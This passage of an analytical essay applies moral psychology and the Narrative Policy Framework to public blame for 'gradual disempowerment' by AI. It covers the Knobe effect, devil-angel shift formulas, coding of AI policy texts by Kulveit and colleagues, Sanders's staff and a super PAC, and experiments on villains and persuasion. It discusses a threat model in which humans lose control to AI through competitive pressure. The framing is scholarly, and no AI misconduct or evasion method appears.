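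These were small samples of people who happened to be in a park, but the result has held up well. *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications, lists two successful attempts from 2018, one of which found a somewhat larger effect than the original. In *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) put the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. There, 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the benefit intentional. The gap was wider among managers than among other people, and narrower, though still large, among first-generation immigrants.

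At least one study clearly failed to replicate the Knobe effect. In *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, Rasouli Manesh tested sixteen scenarios on 416 Iranian students. Each scenario had only 26 readers, but that should be enough to detect a gap as wide as Knobe's. The variety of scenarios or the difference between the populations may better explain the result. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that every audience will react to every foreseen harm as New Yorkers and Germans reacted to the chairman.

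The result means that people judge intent by more than what somebody knew. By the criteria of Stone's typology, the chairman belongs in the same cell in both versions, but most participants moved him according to whether the outcome was bad. This gives a considerable advantage to anyone who wants to move a harm from inadvertent to intentional, since the audience already leans that way. Blame doesn't require intent, either. The Germans who said the chairman had not harmed the environment intentionally still gave him 3.7 on a blame scale from 1 to 6.

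It is less clear how far this carries over to gradual disempowerment. The chairman is one man, his vice-president tells him that the harm will happen, and he announces that he doesn't care. The story therefore supplies the evidence of knowledge and indifference that campaigners and lawyers usually have to search for. Michael and Szigeti found in *The Group Knobe Effect* that people also attribute intentions to groups more readily when a side effect is bad, and that they blame the group itself, not only its members. So a company or a ministry can take the chairman's place, but a whole economy probably can't, because its members never met to approve a programme.

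Mechanize most resembles Knobe's chairman because it has named founders, a stated aim and a public answer to the objection about jobs. The benefits office is much less like him. For it to match, its manager would have to be told in year 2 that the council was going to lose control, and then say that this didn't matter. Knobe warned that ordinary language doesn't settle what is truly intentional, so his results are evidence about which accusations people will believe, but they can't establish which are true.

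### Is the missing villain a fact about the world?

Perhaps gradual disempowerment lacks a villain only because its theorists describe it so abstractly. In August 2026 Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, made a related criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*. He argues that gradual scenarios leave out social mechanisms, by which he means the recurring processes through which people and institutions influence how a technology spreads. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops, but in his reading all of them make the danger worse, and nobody successfully pushes back.

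Jedlička lists several mechanisms that could change the course of events. People act on their interpretation of a situation, as when a false rumour causes a run on a sound bank. They also organise, and their opponents organise in response. He imagines a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI opposing a bloc of people displaced by it. Early decisions can fix a path for generations, as the British parliament's choice of a railway gauge did in 1846. Countries with different institutions will adopt AI at different speeds. Individuals may grow attached to AI companions or resent them as a threat to their freedom. He adds that whom the public blames for a round of lay-offs matters more than whether AI really caused it.

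His criticism is mainly about prediction, but it also applies to blame. An account whose only actors are "firms", "states" and "culture" cannot include a villain, even if somebody is guilty. One could describe the Atlantic slave trade entirely through sugar prices, shipping costs and the demand for labour, without mentioning a single slave trader. The trade would even pass the replacement test, since another captain would have replaced any who resigned, but that doesn't make the captains innocent.

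The same is true of the benefits office. Suppose an official warned the finance ministry in year 4 that no city would be able to go back to caseworkers, and the minister deleted the warning before the budget was published. A one-line summary of the new grant formula would read the same as before, so somebody would have to read the files to learn whether there was a culprit.

Kulveit and colleagues have a good reply to this, because their argument doesn't require everyone involved to be innocent. They claim that an incremental rise in AI capabilities could disempower people "without any coordinated power-seeking", so the process doesn't need a villain, though it may have one. Greedy or reckless people will speed it up, but competition will keep it going even if someone removes them. A distant view suits this argument, just as an engineer can predict the pressure in a boiler without following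 each molecule.

They can also answer the point about resistance. People who notice what is happening may still be unable to stop it, since every institution they could use is under the same pressure. Past resistance also depended on leverage that AI would remove. Jedlička cites the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded protection against AI. They had bargaining power because the studios needed scripts, and strikers whose work nobody needs would not have it. His other examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812. He concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

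But this reply is stronger for the later stages than for the present, when most employers still need workers and most governments still need their taxes. It also depends on competition being so tight that one person's choice makes no difference. That is plausible for a city manager, who can't run a deficit for long, but much less so for a finance minister who sets the terms for every city at once, or for the leaders of the few companies that train the most capable models. If there are culprits, they are more likely to be such ministers and company leaders.

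## How the Narrative Policy Framework takes a policy story apart

Knobe's experiments suggest which accusations people will believe, but they don't measure who makes such accusations about AI, or how often. To study that, researchers can use the Narrative Policy Framework (NPF) to compare texts as different as an academic paper and a campaign statement. They break each policy story into standard parts, count them, and test how the parts affect an audience.

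The political scientists Michael Jones and Mark McBeth named the framework in 2010, after a decade of argument in their field. As Shanahan, Jones and colleagues recall in *The Narrative Policy Framework*, one camp held that people construct policy problems through stories, while the other wanted clear hypotheses that data could refute. The framework's founders tried to satisfy both. They accept that people give different meanings to the same facts, but they think these meanings vary in measurable patterns. The approach spread quickly. Shanahan, McBeth and Jones (2022) reported in *Innovations and Future Directions for the Narrative Policy Framework* that a Google Scholar search for the name returned more than 2,300 articles.

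### Setting, characters, plot and moral

Suppose a carer writes to the local newspaper about year 6 at the benefits office. An NPF researcher would look for four elements in the letter:

- **Setting:** the background that people in the dispute mostly take for granted, such as the ministry's grant formula and the rules on irregular income.
- **Characters:** victims who suffer the harm, villains who do it, and heroes who relieve it or promise to. The carer is a victim, and a councillor who takes up the case might be a hero.
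- **Plot:** what connects the characters over time. The council votes for better payments, nothing arrives, and the carer falls behind with the rent.
- **Moral:** usually the policy the narrator wants, such as bringing back caseworkers.

A text doesn't need all four to be a policy narrative. Most NPF researchers define a policy narrative as a text with at least one character and some reference to a public policy, so it can qualify without anyone to blame. "Carers are losing money under the new payment system" qualifies, although it has a victim and no villain. A table of how many claims the software settled each month doesn't qualify, because it has no characters.

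Researchers apply the framework at three levels. At the micro level they study individuals, mostly through experiments in which people read different versions of a story. At the meso level they study the stories that campaigners, companies and politicians tell in a policy dispute, mostly by coding documents. At the macro level they study stories that a whole culture or institution takes for granted, such as "progress is good". An argument over whether the market or the government should direct progress is a meso-level dispute in which both sides accept that story.

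### How narrators use the parts

Narrators also choose how many people to involve. A group that thinks it is losing has a reason to widen the conflict, so it describes the policy as benefiting a few people and harming many. A group that is winning would rather keep bystanders out. Shanahan and colleagues found this pattern in the dispute over a wind farm off Cape Cod in Massachusetts. The losing side, which opposed the wind farm, described a policy that benefits a few and harms many 88% of the time, compared with 46% for the winning side. (The developer abandoned the project in 2017, so the winning side eventually lost.) Later studies support the pattern less clearly. Some found that a group's position on the policy predicts its choice of story better than whether it is winning.

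NPF researchers use part of Stone's typology to classify the causes in a story. Shanahan and colleagues list intentional, inadvertent, accidental and mechanical causes but leave out complex ones. They also take "inadvertent" to mean that no one is at fault, whereas Stone includes carelessness under that heading. Gradual disempowerment is best classified as having a complex cause, so the standard scheme has no code for it. A coder who chose "inadvertent" as the nearest match would record that nobody is to blame.

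The strategy that researchers have measured most often is the devil-angel shift. The idea of a devil shift dates from 1987, when Paul Sabatier and colleagues observed that political opponents tend to see each other as more malicious and more powerful than they are. An angel shift is the opposite tendency, in which a group dwells on its own ability to solve the problem. Shanahan and three co-authors published a formula for the two in 2013:

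**(narrator as hero − opponents as villains) / (all heroes + all villains)**

The score runs from −1, when a story has only villains, to +1, when it has only heroes. *Sanctuary Cities, Focusing Events, and the Solidarity Shift* (Smith-Walter, Fritz and O'Doherty, 2022) explains that the printed formula contained an error, which another team, led by Tanya Heikkila, noticed and cleared up with Shanahan in 2014. The corrected denominator includes only the characters that appear in the numerator, and the narrator's allies count as part of the narrator's side. Smith-Walter and colleagues use a simpler version, (H − V) / (H + V), which counts every hero (H) and villain (V) whichever side they are on.

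These differences can change the result. For example, a residents' group might publish a leaflet about the benefits office. In it, the group presents itself as a hero three times and the city's neutral ombudsman as a hero three times. The group blames its opponent, the finance ministry, five times, and benefit fraudsters, who take no side in the dispute, once.

| Version | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
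| As printed in 2013 | (3 − 5) / (6 + 6) | −0.17 |
| As corrected in 2014 | (3 − 5) / (3 + 5) | −0.25 |
| All heroes and villains | (6 − 6) / (6 + 6) | 0 |

The same leaflet can show a mild devil shift or none, depending on the version of the measure, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same version.

Smith-Walter and colleagues applied their devil shift formula to 164 documents about American "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with federal deportation efforts. Opponents of these cities scored −0.495 on average, a marked devil shift, and supporters scored −0.075. The difference is large, but it doesn't show which side was being fair. Sabatier's idea was about exaggeration, but the formula has no term for whether an accusation is true, so a campaigner who exposes a real culprit gets the same score as one who invents a villain. Heikkila's team pointed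 out that the score also ignores how powerful the narrator makes the opponents seem.

Victims don't enter the formula either. To include them, Smith-Walter and colleagues proposed a "solidarity shift", which subtracts the number of heroes and villains from the number of victims and divides by the total number of characters. If the leaflet mentioned victims 20 times, it would score (20 − 12) / (20 + 12), or 0.25. Shanahan and colleagues welcomed this as a missing strategy. But the first results need checking, because the published average for documents opposing sanctuary cities is +0.609. These documents averaged 2.44 victims and almost seven heroes and villains, which should give a clearly negative score. Averaging the documents' separate scores can give a different result from calculating one score from the average counts, but that is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

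### Three stories about AI

The framework is easiest to apply to AI using texts that disagree. Two such texts are the executive summaries of *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, and of the October 2025 report on AI and jobs by Bernie Sanders's staff on the Senate labour committee, where his side was in the minority.

The third comes from Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Its backers include OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The launch release, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), describes a mission to keep the United States the global leader in AI. Fortune (2025) and SiliconANGLE (2025) quote a sharper statement that the group's leaders, Zac Moffatt and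 Josh Vlasto, gave to the Wall Street Journal in August 2025. The table treats the release and the statement as one text.

| | Kulveit and colleagues | Senator Sanders's office | Leading the Future, quoted by Fortune and SiliconANGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hero** | None: "no one has a concrete plausible plan" | Congress and the public: they "must stand up and fight back" | Leading the Future: "the ecosystem that is going to be the counterforce" |
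| **Villain** | None, only pressures: "Decision-makers at all levels will soon face pressures to reduce human involvement" | Billionaires, corporations and the Trump administration, which is "poised to only entrench the power of these executives" | Unnamed opponents: "a vast force out there" |
| **Victim** | Humanity: "it could plausibly lead to human extinction" | Workers: AI and automation "could replace nearly 100 million jobs" | Workers: the force would "prevent the American worker from benefiting" |
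| **Cause** | Complex: "pressures on each societal system bleed into the others" | Intentional: "their goal is to make it easier to pay workers less" | Intentional: the force is "looking to slow down AI deployment" |
| **Moral** | Almost none: "some proposals for slowing or averting this process" | Nine measures, including "a robot tax on large corporations" | Resist "policies that stifle innovation" and a "patchwork of regulation" |

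The paper by Kulveit and colleagues easily meets the minimum definition of a policy narrative, since it has a victim (everybody) and refers to policy. But hardly anyone in its summary could be a hero, because competition removes the people who resist. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to that role when they mention their proposals, but they don't describe these until later in the paper. Someone who reads only the summary therefore learns that humanity is in danger but not what to ask a government to do.

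Sanders's staff assign every role in their story. They name four billionaires and list the profits of Amazon, Walmart, UnitedHealth and JPMorganChase alongside the pay of individual executives. Their proposals include a 32-hour week without loss of pay and seats for workers on company boards. Sanders's office was even blunter in the press release, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, where it blamed a "handful of oligarchs who have rigged our economy for decades".

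The staff also insist that "there is nothing inevitable about the impact of technology on our society", and that the impact depends on choices executives are making now. In Stone's terms, they are moving job losses out of the accidental cell. Their evidence about who is investing in automation is much better than their evidence about the size of the harm. They got the figure of nearly 100 million jobs by asking ChatGPT to go through federal job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could do. They acknowledge that no one knows what will happen, but readers are more likely to remember the number and the names than that caveat.

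Leading the Future tells almost the same story with the roles reversed. The victim is again the American worker, but the harm comes from people who would slow AI down. Moffatt and Vlasto don't identify the "vast force", which lets each listener supply a name and makes the accusation hard to check. In this story, China would benefit from bad policy, but it is more of a rival than a villain because nobody in the text describes anything it has done.

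The group's tone later changed. When it endorsed three Democrats in May 2026, Vlasto spoke of "putting the politics and extremes aside", as Axios reported, and the group cast the candidates as heroes who would pass a national framework, create jobs and protect children. One statement can't establish a trend, but this one fits the pattern of an angel shift. In April, advocacy organisations had urged Democrats to reject the group's support. Their list of Americans' worries about AI, quoted in Axios's *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), included "the concentration of power in a handful of technology companies". That worry comes closer to gradual disempowerment than anything in Leading the Future's own statements, but it already assigns the lost influence to particular firms.

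### Can competition be a villain?

The hardest coding decision in the table is leaving the villain cell empty for Kulveit and colleagues. In their account, competition and AI systems that replace people both do a great deal of harm. One could code either as a villain, since NPF researchers often accept characters that aren't people. In the sanctuary city documents, Smith-Walter and colleagues coded pieces of legislation as heroes, and the economy and the US Constitution as victims. Their codebook also has an entry for technology.

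A coder who follows this precedent gets a strange result for the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. With no heroes and no villains, the devil-angel formula comes to 0/0, so the paper has no score. If "competition" counts as one villain, the simple version of the formula gives (0 − 1) / (0 + 1), or −1, the most extreme devil shift possible. That choice would give a paper that accuses nobody a stronger devil shift than Sanders's report. The corrected 2014 formula avoids this because competition isn't an opposing group in the debate, but it still leaves the paper without a score.

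For questions about blame, a better rule is to reserve "villain" for someone who could have acted otherwise. Nobody can sue competition or vote it out of office, so it belongs in the setting or the plot. Under this rule, the strongest candidates for villain are the companies that Kulveit and colleagues expect to lobby for automation. Kulveit and colleagues write of these companies that economic incentives "will also push them to influence states and culture", so the companies are partly agents and partly under pressure themselves. Another coder could reasonably call them villains.

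An AI can be the villain of a takeover story, but in the summary by Kulveit and colleagues it is mostly something that somebody chooses to use. So coders would do best to record "AI as a tool" and "AI as an agent" separately, and to note who is using the tool. In Sanders's report, for example, corporations use "artificial labor" against workers, so the villain is the corporation.

The score also depends on what the researcher counts as one character. One can count Congress, the public and Jennifer Abruzzo, a dismissed labour official whose work the staff praise, among the heroes in their summary. If the villains are four groups (billionaires, large employers, AI companies and the Trump administration), the simple score is (3 − 4) / (3 + 4), or −0.14. If they are the five people and ten companies that the staff name, it is (3 − 15) / (3 + 15), or −0.67. Neither count is wrong, but a researcher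 who chose between them after seeing the results could make the summary look more or less hostile.

### How far coders agree

Researchers usually have two or more people code the same texts and then calculate Krippendorff's alpha:

**α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)**

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agreed no more than they would by chance. *The Narrative Policy Framework*, a review of the field by Schlaufer, Kuenzler and colleagues (2022), applies the usual standard, under which values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 support only tentative conclusions.

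Villains seem to be the hardest characters for annotators to agree on. In *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse* (Otmakhova and Frermann, 2025), four annotators identified the main hero, villain and victim in American news articles about climate change. Across 100 articles, their agreement (alpha) was 0.81 for victims, 0.76 for heroes and 0.67 for villains. Like climate change, gradual disempowerment has many contributors and no single author, so coders of texts about AI should probably expect similar difficulty agreeing on villains.

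Breaking a story into parts did improve agreement between annotators. They agreed 37% of the time when they chose directly from descriptions of 16 complete narratives, and 63% of the time when Otmakhova and Frermann derived the narrative from the separately coded parts. Otmakhova and Frermann also recorded which character an article focuses on, because two articles with the same cast can differ in whether they mainly praise the hero or condemn the villain.

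Smith-Walter and colleagues report higher agreement, but their coders had an easier task because they looked for characters from a fixed list. Their alpha scores can still mislead. Coders disagreed about veterans only once in 492 decisions, but alpha was just 0.666 because veterans hardly ever appeared, so chance alone would have produced almost complete agreement. Coders can also agree on a bad rule. If the codebook told everyone to treat "competition" as a villain, alpha would be high, but the −1 would be no more meaningful.

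### Existing studies of AI policy stories

Few researchers have coded AI policy this way. Schlaufer and colleagues reviewed 157 NPF articles, which deal mostly with environmental policy. Of the 106 empirical studies of a single country, 74 were about the United States.

One later application covers 59 documents about students' use of AI from 12 American public universities. Faculty and administrators were the most common heroes, while students appeared both as capable users and as victims. Almost half of the plots were about opportunity. Of the morals, 46% were to regulate AI, 39% to teach responsible use and 14% to ban it. AI appeared as a villain mainly when somebody misused it, which supports coding the user separately from the tool. Because a university has an obvious person in charge of its rules, these results provide little evidence about harms that nobody controls.

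Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* uses case studies instead of counting characters. Its examples include the comparison with Sputnik, the Soviet satellite that reached space before any American one, and rival beliefs about what AI is. Boine argues that such stories determine what the regulatory framework covers. If she is right, a story without a villain can still shape the law through this macro-level effect, which a count of heroes and villains would miss.

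### Does the method turn everything into a drama?

Interpretive scholars such as Frank Fischer have long objected to the idea behind the NPF. They hold that each policy story is unique in form and content, so a standard cast and plot will distort it. A coder whose scheme includes a villain will be tempted to find one, and will describe a text without one as incomplete.

Shanahan and colleagues reply that the content of stories varies but their structure recurs. A dispute about windmills near Nantucket involves different people and landscapes from one in Montana, yet supporters of the windmills in both places can argue that the whole country suffers without them. Researchers can also compare content by looking at such strategies and the beliefs behind them. The framework's founders also accept interviews and other qualitative methods, so researchers don't have to reduce a text to a score.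 The minimum definition of a policy narrative allows a coder to record no villain. Smith-Walter and colleagues excluded documents that contained no policy narrative before they counted anything.

This answer works well for Sanders's report and for Leading the Future, which plainly have heroes and villains. It is less convincing for Kulveit and colleagues, because their argument rests on feedback loops, which the framework can record only as "plot". The simplest fix would be to restore Stone's complex causes to the list and treat an empty villain cell as a finding. Coders could then distinguish an author who has left out a culprit from one who argues that the harm would continue whichever culprit was removed.

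Another weakness is that the NPF lacks clear explanations of power, as Shanahan, DeLeo and colleagues (2025) concede in *Narrative power in the narrative policy framework*. They suggest experiments and comparisons to measure what a story changes. The table gives each of the three AI texts one column, though the people behind them have different kinds of power. A senator can demand answers from companies, and Leading the Future reported about $51 million in cash in the spring of 2026, while Kulveit and colleagues had a research paper.

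## What a villain adds to a story's reach and persuasive power

The warning by Kulveit and colleagues has to spread and persuade by itself, and it could lose support because it has no villain. People might be less likely to share it, forget it sooner, or be less likely to change their views on policy. A story can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. A post that accuses the finance ministry of robbing carers could reach a million people without persuading any of them that the ministry should rewrite its grant formula.

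### How much further stories with villains spread

The clearest measurements of sharing come from climate politics. In *Virality*, Gehring and Grigoletto (2025) analysed 1.15 million American tweets about climate policy from 2010 to 2021. They used large language models to identify the characters in each tweet and classify their portrayal as hero, villain, victim or neutral. For example, "Oil companies have lied to us for decades" casts the companies as villains, while "Oil companies publish their results today" is neutral. They then compared how often people retweeted each kind of tweet.

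Tweets with a hero got 56% more retweets than comparable neutral tweets, and tweets with a villain got 152% more. Tweets that combined a villain with another role, such as a victim the villain harms, also got many more retweets.

The comparison controls for differences between authors and for the language and emotion of the tweets, so the gain isn't simply due to angry words or popular accounts. But because the study didn't assign villains to tweets at random, no set of controls can fully rule out other explanations, such as people being more likely to name a villain on days when there is a scandal to share.

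Gehring and Grigoletto also found that human characters increased sharing. If this holds for AI, a post about the benefits office would probably spread further by blaming the people who sell the software than by blaming the software itself.

Tweets by members of Congress also spread further when they assign blame. In *Blameocracy*, Bilotta, Binetti and Manferdini (2025) labelled 3,958 tweets by hand, trained a language model on them and used it to classify 4.2 million tweets by members of Congress from 2012 to 2023. They counted a tweet as blame if it linked a political actor to a bad outcome, and as credit if it linked one to a good outcome. The October 2026 version of the paper reports that blame tweets received nearly four times as many retweets as other tweets. Blame and credit together grew from about a fifth of all tweets in the sample to nearly half.

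Retweets are a poor guide to what most people think, though. *The Psychology of Virality* (Rathje and Van Bavel, 2025), a review, describes a "paradox of virality" in which widely shared content is often not widely liked. People can share a post because it makes them furious, or to show friends how foolish the other side is. A villain may therefore help a story reach many more people without making them agree with it.

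### What readers remember

Gehring and Grigoletto ran three online experiments with 3,000 participants to test how stories affect readers. They registered their plans in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering analysis after seeing the data. Participants read messages containing some of the most common and most viral pairings of characters and roles from the tweets.

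The stories changed both what participants believed about a character and their "revealed preferences", the preferences inferred from what people choose instead of what they say. Participants remembered the characters and their roles better, but did not remember objective facts any better. A single exposure wasn't enough to change their support for specific policies.

These results count against making the software firm a villain as a way to fix the benefits office. Readers would probably remember the firm and think worse of it, but they would be less likely to remember the grant formula, which they would need to know about to ask for the right change.

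Shanahan and colleagues draw on psychology for a possible explanation. People register something as good or bad about 100 to 250 milliseconds before they consciously think about it, and this first reaction directs their attention. A greedy company seems more likely than a formula to provoke such a reaction. This explanation fits the memory results, but so does a simpler one, that people are used to following stories through their characters.

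The roles in a story can also affect how readers retell it. *The influence of narratives on subsequent narratives about immigration* (2024) reports an experiment in which people in Spain and Hungary read about immigrants as profiteers, victims or heroes, then wrote a message to share on social media. In Spain, readers of the hero version wrote more positively and analytically. The victim version produced a sense of community and shared experience. The choice of roles may therefore influence people who never see the original story, although the experiment did not track the messages after they were written.

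### From disliking a villain to supporting a policy

NPF researchers have tested more directly whether characters change policy views. The most detailed of these experiments is in *Cultural Characters and Climate Change* (Jones 2013). In April 2009, Jones randomly assigned about 1,500 Americans to read either a list of facts about climate change or one of three stories of about 800 words. All three stories began with the same facts, shared a plot in which progress on climate change had stalled, and presented the reader and society as the victims. About three quarters of their text was identical.

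What changed was who had caused the delay and who had the answer. Jones used three real organisations, each of which was the hero in one story and a villain in the other two:

- The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was the hero of a story in favour of cap and trade, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of emission permits.
- The Club of Rome, an international group known for its warnings about economic growth, was the hero of a story in favour of nuclear energy.
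- Ecodefense, a radical environmental group, was the hero of a story in favour of renewable energy.

Afterwards, participants rated each organisation from 0 to 10. The table shows how much the ratings differed from those of participants who had read only the facts.

| Organisation | As hero | As villain (two stories) |
|---|---|---|
| Cato Institute | +0.7 | −1.5 and −1.8 |
| Club of Rome | +1.2 | −1.3 and −1.6 |
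| Ecodefense | +0.6 | −1.5 and −1.6 |

Every villain role changed the ratings more than any hero role did. If a story's persuasive power depended only on how strongly readers felt about its characters, the villains should have accounted for most of it.

They apparently didn't. The cap-and-trade story raised support for cap and trade by about 0.8 points out of 10, and the renewable energy story raised support for renewables by about 0.4, which only just passed the lenient, one-sided statistical test that Jones used. The nuclear story did not raise support for nuclear energy. Jones then checked whether readers' feelings about the characters were related to their views on the policies. In all three groups, people who liked the hero more also saw climate change as a greater threat and were more favourable to the hero's policy, by 0.36 to 0.45 points for each extra point of liking. Feelings about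 villains had few such links, and some were the opposite of what would be expected. Among people who read the cap-and-trade story, for example, those who liked the Club of Rome, one of its villains, were more in favour of cap and trade.

Jones concluded that stories persuade mainly through the hero. But he randomized which story people read, not how they felt about the characters, and some of those feelings probably predated the experiment. People who liked Ecodefense tended to support renewable energy even after reading a story that cast Ecodefense as a villain, which looks more like existing sympathy for environmentalism than an effect of the story.

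The ratings of the Cato Institute are better evidence for Jones. When it was the hero, readers who liked it more also saw climate change as a greater threat to themselves. When it was a villain, that link disappeared in one story and slightly reversed in the other. Existing attitudes alone seem unlikely to produce this pattern. But readers may have liked the hero because the story had already persuaded them, rather than the other way around.

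A later experiment found a larger role for villains. In *Fracking Bad Guys*, Zanocco, Song and Jones (2018) studied fracking, the injection of fluid into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas. They used a similar design, with a list of facts and three stories, and recruited 1,145 people in Oregon and Arkansas. The stories had no direct effect on views about regulating fracking, but they affected those views indirectly by changing how readers reacted to the villains.

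The indirect effect is estimated by mediation analysis. In an invented example, a story lowers readers' opinion of a drilling company by 1.5 points, and each point of dislike is associated with 0.2 points more support for regulation. The indirect effect is 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 points. The 1.5 is reliable because readers were assigned the story at random. The 0.2 only compares people who dislike the company with people who don't, and the two groups may differ in many other ways, such as living near a well or distrusting business in general. If one of those differences explains the support for regulation, some or all of the 0.3 is not a real effect. A stronger test would change readers' opinion of the company in some other way, such as with news of an unrelated scandal, and measure whether support for regulation changed too.

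*Lost in Translation* (Peterson, Zanocco and Smith-Walter, 2022) tested whether two stories could increase support for the Covid-19 guidelines of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. People who agreed with the stories also tended to agree with the guidelines, which could be mistaken for persuasion, but neither story changed support for the guidelines. Peterson and colleagues suggest that stories may have little effect on prominent issues where people have already taken a party's side. A story about gradual disempowerment might have more effect, because most people have yet to form a view on it.

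The kind of policy at stake may explain why heroes mattered most in the climate study and villains in the fracking study. A regulation restrains somebody, so people who distrust whoever it would restrain have a reason to support it. Participants in the climate study were judging solutions, and a solution needs someone credible to recommend it. Neither experiment tested this explanation, but if it is right, a villain would help a campaign to ban the benefits office's software more than it would help a campaign to pay for caseworkers.

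### What blame does for the person who assigns it

Politicians have a reason to name villains even if no policy follows. Bilotta and colleagues matched tweets by members of Congress with 40.1 million donations of less than $1,000 each. Politicians may tweet more blame when money is already coming in, so the researchers had to isolate the effect of the tweets. Twitter took off at a festival in Texas in 2007, and its early spread left some counties with more users than others for reasons that had little to do with politics. This let the researchers check whether, in months when a politician tweeted more blame, that politician raised more money in the counties with more Twitter users.

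Blame raised more money than credit. In a county with average Twitter use, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of blame raised income from small donations by about 2.6%, compared with 0.5% for a similar increase in credit. Blame worked mostly by bringing in new donors. Donors with extreme views responded well to blame and badly to credit, while moderate donors did the opposite.

Voters also responded to blame, but only briefly. Using 92,211 survey responses from before the 2020 House elections, Bilotta and colleagues found that support for a representative rose by 1 percentage point in the week after a day when all of the representative's tweets assigned blame. The gain was 1.4 points among people who got political news from social media. The overall gain faded within two weeks. The estimate for days devoted entirely to credit was smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

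To check whether voters and donors simply reward hostility, Bilotta and colleagues repeated both analyses with negative tweets, such as plain insults, that did not say anyone had caused anything. These tweets did not bring the same gains. Voters and donors seem to respond to the accusation that somebody's actions led to a bad outcome, as Stone would expect.

Accuracy seems to matter much less. Bilotta and colleagues used AI to help compare the tweets' economic claims with standard economic reasoning, and only about 10% held up as stated. Few were baseless, but most left out necessary qualifications, and claims that blamed someone did so more often than claims that gave credit. Some of these omissions are due to the short length of tweets.

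These benefits all go to the accuser, and they do not show whether voters came to support a bill or whether Congress passed one. Bilotta and colleagues also counted only blame directed at political actors, such as a party, an administration or a politically aligned organisation. Blaming the US Treasury for what happened at the benefits office would fit their definition, but blaming only the software firm probably wouldn't. Their results are better evidence about party politics than about campaigns against AI companies.

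### Whether the storyteller matters

NPF researchers expect people to find a story more persuasive if they trust its narrator. Earlier studies gave mixed results, perhaps because some also varied whether the story matched the audience's beliefs.

Shanahan, DeLeo and colleagues (2026), in *How proximity and trust of policy narrators motivate their audience*, varied the narrator separately. They showed 2,268 people a picture message in favour of the Covid-19 vaccine and attributed it to "your friend", "your doctor", "the CDC" or just "someone". In some versions they asked people to protect themselves, in others to protect their circle or their community, and in a plain version only to get the vaccine. The reader was always the hero who could provide the protection, so the experiment tested narrators and victims but not villains.

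The choice of narrator alone had no significant effect on people's motivation to get vaccinated, but a friend did have an effect when the message was also about someone close, as in "protect yourself". This was surprising because in an earlier round of the study, without named narrators, messages about one's circle and community had worked better than the one about oneself. People who trusted their friends as a source were more motivated, while trust in the more distant narrators was associated with emotional reactions.

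By this evidence, a neighbour's account of how the benefits office treated her might persuade a listener more than a research paper about humanity, at least if the listener also depends on the office. But a person can get vaccinated alone this week. Shanahan and colleagues cite earlier findings that close and concrete messages suit immediate action, while distant and abstract ones suit long-term goals such as health care policy. Asking a parliament to change how it funds every benefits office is much closer to a long-term goal, so an expert or an institution might be the better narrator.

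### Changing the culprit and keeping the facts

To find out what a villain adds, researchers would need to give people two versions of a story that differ only in whether someone is to blame. The existing experiments come close but don't quite do this. When Jones changed the villains, he also changed the heroes and the policies, and his list of facts had no characters. The immigration experiment put the same group in different roles, but it analysed the messages that participants wrote.

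*Can Narratives Affect Opinion Polarization?* also comes close to testing what a villain adds. It describes an experiment that compared two accounts of where the Covid-19 virus came from, a laboratory or nature. In Stone's terms, the laboratory account offers somebody to blame, while the natural one is an accident. The laboratory account widened the gap between people in Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning states in their views on foreign trade and on preventing climate change. The natural account seemed to widen it less. But the two accounts make different factual claims, so the difference may be due to what people learned rather than whom they blamed.

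Even so, the result complicates the finding that stories with villains don't change policy views. If a story moves people in one place towards a policy and people in another place away from it, an experiment that reports only averages could find no effect, even though the story had driven the two groups further apart. This could explain some of the null results on climate and fracking, and such a split would be a serious problem for a campaign that needed votes from both parties.

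The topics are a further problem. People who tweeted about climate change in the 2010s could draw on decades of accusations against oil companies, and members of Congress mostly blame the other party. It may be much harder to make a villain of an organisation that the audience has never thought about. But in Jones's study, almost 47% of those who read only the facts had no opinion of the Club of Rome. That share was smaller among people who read a story about it, and they rated it lower when it was the villain. So a story can give people a low opinion of an organisation they barely know, but Jones found little sign that this helped the story's policy.

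No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have added a villain to a harm with no established culprit while keeping the facts and the remedy the same. The benefits office would make a good test. One group would read an account of the six years that blames nobody, a second would read the same account with a few sentences blaming the software firm, and a third would read a version that blames the finance ministry. Every version would end by proposing a grant that pays cities to keep caseworkers. A week later, the researchers would ask what people remembered, whether they had told anyone about the story and whether they supported the grant. They would also ask about penalties for the firm, in case the villain had increased support for a different remedy.

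A fourth version should have a hero and no villain, for instance a councillor who persuades a neighbouring city to lend its caseworkers and shows that the office can run with them. The summary by Kulveit and colleagues has neither a hero nor a villain, so its lack of a villain may not be the main reason it persuades fewer people than it could. If Jones is right about heroes, the councillor's story would win more support for the grant than either accusation, even if far fewer people shared it.

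## Whom people blame when machines take jobs

Job loss is the closest substitute for the missing experiment. When a factory replaces workers with machines, the harm is often structural, because an owner who didn't buy them would lose orders to a rival who did. People can blame a villain for the loss, such as foreign competitors, immigrants or bad managers, or they can attribute it to new technology, with no villain. Researchers were comparing these explanations before ChatGPT appeared, so most of their results concern an earlier kind of automation.

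### One factory closure, six explanations

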